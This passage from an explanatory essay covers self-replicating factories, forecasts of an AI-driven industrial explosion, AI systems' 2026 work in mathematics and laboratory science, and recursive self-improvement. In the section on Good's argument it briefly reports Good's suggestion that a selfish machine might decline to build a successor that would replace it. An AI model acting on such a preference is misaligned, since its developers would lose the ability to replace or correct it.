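Whether a factory can grow this way depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. Freitas and Zachary also ask whether it can supply its own information, since a factory that needs instructions from Earth is not self-sufficient either. The factory must make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Whatever it cannot make must be imported, and engineers call these imports "vitamin parts".

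The closure range of 90 to 96 per cent often credited to the 1980 study comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and were not designed to copy themselves. The 1980 team itself calculated how much lunar soil a factory would need to supply each chemical element. If an element makes up a fraction *O* of the factory's mass and a fraction *I* of lunar soil, and the chemical plant recovers a fraction *E* of it, each kilogram of factory requires *O*/(*E* × *I*) kilograms of soil. Lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so with 93 per cent recovery a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. Carbon makes up only 104 parts per million of the soil, so if the same machine were 1 per cent carbon, it would need more than 100 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the carbon.

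The hardest element to obtain therefore determines the amount of digging. The lunar design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the 84 elements of American industry would have needed 2,984 kilograms. In every case the first 90 per cent took only 2 to 14 kilograms, and the rest took much more. The team concluded that importing the last 5 or 10 per cent might make more economic sense.

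A factory that can obtain silicon may still be unable to make a processor. Every machine added to fill a gap contains parts of its own, which may need further machines. Suppose a design starts with *n* kinds of part, and that making each kind requires on average *r* new kinds. The total is *n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals *n*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. If *n* is 1,000, the total is 10,000 when *r* is 0.9 and 100,000 when *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The world economy makes all its own machines, so a set of machines that can make all its own parts, with people to run them, does exist. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that the minimum size of such a set was unknown.

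Partial closure may make economic sense, but it makes the factory's growth depend on imports. At 96 per cent closure by mass, adding a million tonnes in a year requires 40,000 tonnes of imports, and the following year's doubling requires 80,000. If the supplier can send only a fixed amount each year, growth stops being exponential. Each imported tonne is enough for 25 tonnes of new factory, so imports of 4,000 tonnes a year would limit growth to 100,000 tonnes a year.

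The imports would also be the hardest parts to make, typically microchips, precision instruments and ball bearings. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reported that manufacturers shipped about 12.3 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2024. At the usual thickness, these weighed roughly 14,000 tonnes. If chips made up even a third of the 40,000 tonnes, the factory would need almost a year of the world's wafer shipments. A growing factory with 96 per cent closure still depends on whoever runs the industry that supplies these parts, and they could stop its growth by ending the shipments.

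Engineers disagree about whether to start below full closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats closure of nearly 100 per cent in matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, with people on Earth operating it at first. The machines would begin by making crude tools and work towards full closure and autonomy. The projected result ranges from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots, depending on how fast manufacturing goes. That range is too wide for the plan to be much use as a forecast, but the plan shows that a replicating factory need not arrive complete.

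### What existing machines can make

The NASA team proposed to develop its factory in four stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same, which the team called a fertility test. The robot would next assemble other useful products, then make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally make them from ore. No machine has completed all four stages, and most existing examples complete only a small part of one.

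RepRap is the best-known attempt. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. Early models printed about half of their parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the printers. In *RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (2011), Rhys Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 machines existed two and a half years after the first design was released. They spread that fast because hobbyists wanted printers and built them, just as Butler's machines relied on people who profited from breeding them.

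Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues put xenobots in a dish of loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and after about five days some of the piles had become new swimming clumps. The process usually died out after one or two generations. A computer search found a roughly C-shaped parent that extended the process to up to four generations. The xenobots resemble von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts because the researchers supplied complete living cells, by far the most complicated component.

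Industrial robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open in November 1980. It was to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth after five years with 200. The company estimated that an ordinary machine factory with the same output would need more than ten times as many workers. But the plant's low staffing did not measure closure, because its robots worked on parts from a much larger industry.

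In March 2025, the American company Figure announced a factory that would make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and said its own humanoids would help build them. People elsewhere would still make the chips, motors and magnets.

The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* reports that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Installations had exceeded 500,000 for four years running, with little growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* covers more kinds of robot, including drones, and finds that output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by kind. Its figures imply that manufacturers make only about 17,000 humanoids a year.

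Chip factories are already highly automated. Workers rarely handle the wafers, which overhead vehicles carry from one machine to the next. But people install and maintain the equipment, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. ASML says each of these machines has more than 100,000 parts. Robots therefore do much of the handling involved in making a chip but little of the work of building the factory, and an autonomous replicator would have to do both.

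### The industrial explosion

Recent forecasts assume that AI will be able to do all the mental work that people do in industry. *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2025, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace these workers, and the factories and robots together could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. The third depends on nanotechnology, very small machines that could build almost any structure the laws of physics allow.

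The first stage needs a large gain in productivity. If AI took over all office work and every office worker moved to a factory or a building site, the number of manual workers might double or triple. The rest of the tenfold increase would have to come from better instructions and management, and productivity has rarely improved that much so quickly.

The estimate for the second stage has more support. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he explains that he starts from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. These tables can be used to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour were free.

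A simplified version shows how such a calculation works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *k* dollars' worth of buildings and machines, a fraction *d* of which wears out every year. If labour is free and the economy reinvests everything, it grows at a rate of

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

and doubles every ln 2/*g* years. With made-up but not unreasonable values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *k* and 0.1 for *d*, growth is 73 per cent a year and the doubling time is just under a year. If each dollar of output needs twice as much equipment, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how much mining, power generation and chipmaking the economy has to do, since these need far more equipment than assembling robots does.

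In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. Arguments for such speeds rest on living things. One, on the LessWrong page for *The industrial explosion*, uses fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. Engineers might breed large numbers of small fly-like creatures, merge them into bigger biological robots, and have those build ordinary factories and mines.

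| Source | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 3 years | Output of existing robot makers |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 1 working year | Assumption about a lunar factory |
| *The industrial explosion*, second stage | About 1 year | Current physical technology with all mental work automated |
| Binder | About 1 year | Data on American industry, with full automation |
| *The industrial explosion*, forum page | 1–3 days | Fruit flies |

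Only the first and last rows describe something people have observed, and neither describes a self-copying industry. Epoch's robots come from factories that depend on people. Fruit flies show that matter can copy itself within days, but they need warmth, and food made by other organisms. They also contain no steel or processors, so we can infer little from their growth rate about how fast robots could build a chip factory.

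### Supply chains, mines, power and permits

Forecasts of yearly doubling have to allow for construction time. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Epoch AI argues that robot output also can't rise far above its present trend until new factories open. In the simplified model above, the economy grows by a factor of *e*<sup>*gL*</sup> during the *L* years it takes to build a plant, so the first term has to be divided by that factor. A one-year delay raises the doubling time from just under a year to 1.6 years, and a three-year delay raises it to 2.6 years. Robots that worked around the clock would shorten construction by an unknown amount.

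A shortage of one component can also hold back a whole industry. According to Epoch AI, most robot parts do not constrain production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Current supplies would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times present output, though Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. The finding supports both sides, because output could double nearly five times before reaching the current limit, but reducers are the kind of precision component that the lunar designers expected to import.

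Mines are slower still. In *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021), the International Energy Agency found that mining projects took more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Binder argues in the Forethought interview that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Much of the delay comes from exploration, finance and permits rather than digging, and manufacturers can often use a more common metal or a poorer ore. The lunar calculation partly supports him. Production is still possible with a poorer ore, but it requires more digging and more equipment per tonne of output, which lengthens the doubling time.

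Energy limits how long rapid growth could last on Earth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight in under 13 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. More efficient machines would postpone this by a few years, and moving industry into space would avoid it. Output on Earth could therefore double every year for only a short time, though ten doublings would multiply it a thousandfold.

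Governments could also refuse to permit such growth. Binder estimates that output would still double roughly every year under heavy regulation, and he considers restraint unstable because countries that limited their growth would fall behind those that didn't. Vinge made the same argument about AI in general. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race. The argument that restraint is unstable assumes that rivals would notice each other's growth and could not agree to limit it. Mines, power stations and factories are visible from space, so an agreement to limit them would be easier to check than one on software.

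Together, these objections make a doubling time of several years more plausible than one year for the first generation of automated factories, because the slowest essential industry limits how fast the rest can grow. None of them shows that self-copying industry is impossible. Later generations might double faster, since their designers could choose parts and materials that are quick to produce.

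### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build copies of themselves by placing atoms precisely. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, he calculated, one would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before. He warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust, which became known as the gray goo problem. Drexler later lost interest in building self-replicating assemblers.

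Critics disputed whether the machines could work. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and cited enzymes and ribosomes as evidence that molecular machines can build precise structures. Bacteria are tiny replicators that live on what they find around them, so something like gray goo is at least physically conceivable.

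Physics would still limit how fast self-replicating nanomachines could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas, who had worked on the lunar factory, calculated that replicators would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere if their waste heat were to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

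Drexler revised his own position in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), where he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require free-moving replicators. A desktop factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines, each fixed in place and doing one job with purified chemicals that people supplied. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but no component could survive or reproduce outside a factory. A dangerous replicator would have to carry its own power supply, chemical plant and instructions, which would make it much harder to design and less productive than the factory.

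Phoenix and Drexler still thought someone could deliberately build a runaway self-replicating machine, though it would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and they called for a ban. They worried more about the ordinary weapons that cheap molecular factories could produce, because such weapons would be easier to make and governments would want them.

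## Machines that do scientific research

A self-copying factory would depend on inventions that nobody has made, such as a chip plant simple enough for robots to duplicate. According to the design claim, machines will eventually make such inventions better than people do. Inventing usually takes research, so one way to test the claim is to see how much of a scientist's work machines can already do. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In laboratory science, people still did most of the physical work and judging.

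### The steps of research

A research project has roughly six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, carrying it out, checking the result and persuading others to accept it. Scientists often go back to earlier steps. In mathematics, the hypothesis may be a conjecture or an idea for a proof, and carrying out the test means writing the proof in full.

| Step | What machines had done unaided by late 2026 | What people still did |
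|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Possibly posed some narrow mathematical questions, though this is unconfirmed | Set the aims and chose most of the questions |
| Forming a hypothesis | Found ideas for proofs; proposed which yeast genes make which enzymes | Supplied background knowledge and often a direction |
| Designing a test | Planned long proofs; chose yeast strains and growth conditions | Decided what would count as an answer |
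| Carrying it out | Wrote complete proofs and research software; ran routine experiments in a few robot laboratories | Did most physical experiments; built, stocked and repaired the robots |
| Checking | Checked every step of formal proofs | Confirmed that formal statements matched the questions; judged everything without a formal proof |
| Persuading others | Drafted hundreds of manuscripts | Explained the results, answered for them and decided whether to accept them |

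### Sixty-eight open problems

Company announcements are a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Even when a solution is new, companies often leave out how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the computing cost and how much people helped.

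To avoid these gaps, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems, budget and conditions in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom's website listed 652 open problems in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult, each of which would earn a human solver a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

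A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. At about $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average. In less systematic attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing.

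One of the three extra solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. The question was how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>) have this property, and their largest member is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was only about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable large *n*, the fraction can be as small as anyone likes. The disproof cost $405, which was too much for it to count towards the benchmark score.

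The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. The score was also soon out of date. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a single release by OpenAI.

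### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The true rate could be lower, because some results were only partial, or higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor solutions. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

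About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and the rest needed human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

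Experts had read few of the 722 manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals do not establish a low error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper that solved one of his favourite problems.

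Later work has indirectly confirmed one of the most prominent claims. A manuscript in the release claimed that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. This is a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. In November another AI system helped to prove the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker claim, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's own proof is sound.

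### The Riemann Hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much, but computers checked it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

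- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, is correct, as experts had already confirmed.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, and dozens of people reproduced the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one that resembles it.
- Several independent programs accept each step of the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption that the hypothesis is true. The proof could now be wrong only if several separately written programs shared a flaw.

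The proof is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge set the direction of the research and Claude contributed important ideas for combining existing methods. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Lean can confirm the proof but not who contributed which ideas. The Erdős benchmark covers easier problems, but it is better evidence of autonomy because nobody helped the models during their attempts.

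### An enzyme and two computing studies

In biology, the most prominent claim of 2026 led to a dispute over who had done the work. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had already chosen the subject and gathered at least some of the evidence. Claude may still have found something the group had missed, but checking this would require comparing Claude's output with everything it had received.

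A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that its unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem together, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A formal proof can't settle such a dispute, because it shows that a theorem is true without showing where the ideas came from.

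In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less well-defined work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may favor their own approach to a question they have worked on. GPT-6 Astra might also have done better, since it later solved Erdős problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Even so, the study shows that an agent can build and run everything an experiment needs without producing an answer that a specialist would accept.

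### Robot laboratories

Robots have done some physical research for almost two decades. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues presented Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible. Adam used a computer model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes. It then picked yeast strains that lacked those genes, grew them with different nutrients and compared their growth with that of ordinary yeast. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no previous evidence. King's team then confirmed its conclusions by hand.

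Adam formed hypotheses, designed tests and carried them out more than ten years before language models became widely useful. It could do this because its builders had narrowed the biology to one type of question and one type of experiment. They also supplied the metabolic model and the collection of strains, and a technician restocked the machine.

Later robots have worked faster on other narrow tasks. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used instruments designed for people. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture about six times as good at producing hydrogen from water as those it started with. People had chosen the goal and the ten quantities it could vary.

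The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows the risk of letting a machine check its own results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound with disordered atoms for a new, ordered one.

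Language models can supply broader knowledge than Adam had, but people often still do the experiments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, by Kyle Swanson and colleagues (2025), a team of AI agents discussed a project and chose software for it, with occasional guidance from a human researcher. The agents designed 92 small antibody-like proteins meant to bind to the coronavirus. Human scientists made and tested them, and found two that bound better to recent variants.

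### Why mathematics moved first

These fields differ greatly in the cost of checking. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. Each confirmed success then costs

(*c* + *v*)/*p*

on average. On the Erdős benchmark *c* was about $300, *p* was about 0.03 and *v* was close to zero, which gives the $10,000 above. If an expert had to spend $3,000 worth of time on every attempt, each success would cost $110,000. A model that fails 97 per cent of the time is therefore useful only where checking is cheap.

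Checks also have to be accurate. If 3 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a referee accepts all of them and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 38 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so its users can search through thousands of bad attempts without filling the literature with errors. Developers can also use automatic checks in training by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes.

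Human refereeing is much harder to scale up. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees on each. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system, and companies can't safely rely on their own judgement instead. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI was confident in one proof that experts later judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

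Experiments add delays that faster software can't remove. Yeast takes hours or days to grow, and a clinical trial may take years. Suppose a test takes a week and one idea in 33 works. Testing the ideas one after another would take about eight months per success. Testing all 33 at once would take a week, but would require 33 sets of equipment, which people or existing factories have to make. Biological measurements are also noisy, so scientists repeat them before trusting a result. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where earlier experiments have shown that the simulation is accurate.

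Speed alone does not explain the pattern. The studies by Kirgis and colleagues ran entirely on computers, and the agents still failed to satisfy the specialists. No program could check whether a result answered the question well, as Lean can check a proof. The fields likely to automate soonest are therefore those where experiments are quick and results are easy to judge. Parts of software engineering and chip design meet both conditions, which matters for using AI to improve AI.

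### From solving problems to replacing scientists

Forecasts that machines won't replace scientists can look as wrong in hindsight as company announcements. In February 2026, after the first round of First Proof, Howlett (2026) concluded in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared nine months later. But scientists do more than solve problems, and a stronger argument against replacement has to rest on their other work.

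One such part is deciding what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement for a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. A machine that had solved all 68 conjectures would still have worked on problems chosen by Erdős and Bloom. This barrier may not last. Some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had thought of them, rather than anyone at the company. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

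Posing narrow questions is different from setting the aims of research. A company or funding agency decides whether to spend its computing budget on number theory or malaria, and it can keep making that decision even if machines do all the work that follows, much as a laboratory director can set a lab's aims without doing experiments. Machines could therefore replace most working scientists without taking over the direction of science, although directors who no longer understood the work would find it hard to direct well.

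Someone also has to vouch for the results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains that mathematicians expect anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to take full responsibility for it. AGMAI is a group of nine leading mathematicians who advise AI companies without payment. Lean now separates these duties, so the people who certified the Riemann proof vouched for its truth without having to understand the argument. Responsibility is harder to hand to a machine, because a machine has no reputation or money to lose if it is wrong. For ten earlier results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the AI system, while the company accepts responsibility for their correctness. An organisation needs far fewer scientists to take responsibility for the work than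 to produce it.

The deepest disagreement is over whether human understanding is one of the purposes of science. AGMAI considers it paramount. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records that 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 and recommended that formal proofs should supplement existing practice and that people should shape the direction of the subject. These are views about what ought to happen, from people whose profession is at stake, and do not predict what governments and companies will fund. The rules for the million-dollar prize on the Riemann Hypothesis also give some weight to human understanding. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians.

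Human understanding is arguably not essential to science, because much of a result's value does not depend on it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis. If a machine proved the hypothesis, all of them would hold without that assumption, even if nobody ever followed the proof. Patients likewise benefit from drugs whose mechanism is unknown. If the purpose of science is reliable knowledge that people can use, machines could in principle supply it alone.

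Understanding also has practical value, since it helps researchers notice when a formal statement doesn't capture the intended idea and decide what to study next. But machines may learn to do both. The remaining reason for people to seek understanding would then be that they want to understand the world themselves, which machines can help with but can't do for them. Two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had already written 265 pages of a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. He had reduced the proof to 13 simpler statements but had not yet proved any of them in a form that people could read.

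## Machines that design better machines

Much AI research consists of writing code, running it and comparing scores, which makes it a good candidate for early automation. AI systems that took over this work would be designing their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If it works well enough, a small advantage in design could grow into an enormous one.

### Good's argument

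The classic statement of the idea is by I. J. Good, the statistician from whom Vinge took the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
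2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will design better machines than people can.
3. Some of those machines will themselves be better designers, and will go on to design their own successors.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier by enough that progress keeps speeding up.
5. Nothing interrupts the process early on.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

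The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Good did not argue for. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires the designers' skill to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining improvements.

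Three years earlier, Good (1962) had questioned the third premise because a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one that would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This helps only if the machine expects its enlarged version to keep the same goals.

The first premise, however, is stronger than the argument needs. A system that excelled at AI research could start the process even if it were useless at everything else.

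### A model of the feedback

A simple model makes the fourth premise precise. Let *R* be all the research effort spent so far and *A* the capability it has produced, with

*A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r* is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, and their output is proportional to their capability, then in suitable units

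d*R*/d*t* = *A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

For *r* other than 1, going from *R* to 2*R* takes *R*<sup>1−*r*</sup> × (2<sup>1−*r*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *r*). The next doubling starts from 2*R*, so it takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling of *R*, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
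|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Good's fourth premise therefore amounts to claiming that *r* is greater than 1. When *r* is 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite capability, which no physical system can reach. The model leaves out chips, experiments and natural limits, and one of these would constrain growth before then.

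Machines could still overtake people by a wide margin with *r* below 1. At 0.7, for example, capability grows 128-fold over the 30 years. There would be no explosion, so people would have longer to respond.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. The usual measure of improvement is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability takes half as much computing to train. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, *r* is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly assumes this, but it also collects other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If effort triples yearly, the *r* implied by each estimate is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of 3.

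| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers, and outsiders have almost no data on what the companies spend on running AI systems to do research.

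In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought used the history of several kinds of software to argue that *r* could well exceed 1, in which case fully automated AI research might accelerate without additional chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

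In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made their own estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their ranges included values above and below 1, and they found serious problems with the underlying data. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether automated AI research would speed up or slow down.

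### Shortages of chips and experiments

The model treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also need to test their ideas. Suppose experiments take up half of a project's time and thinking and coding the other half. Even infinitely fast thinkers would then only halve the total. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

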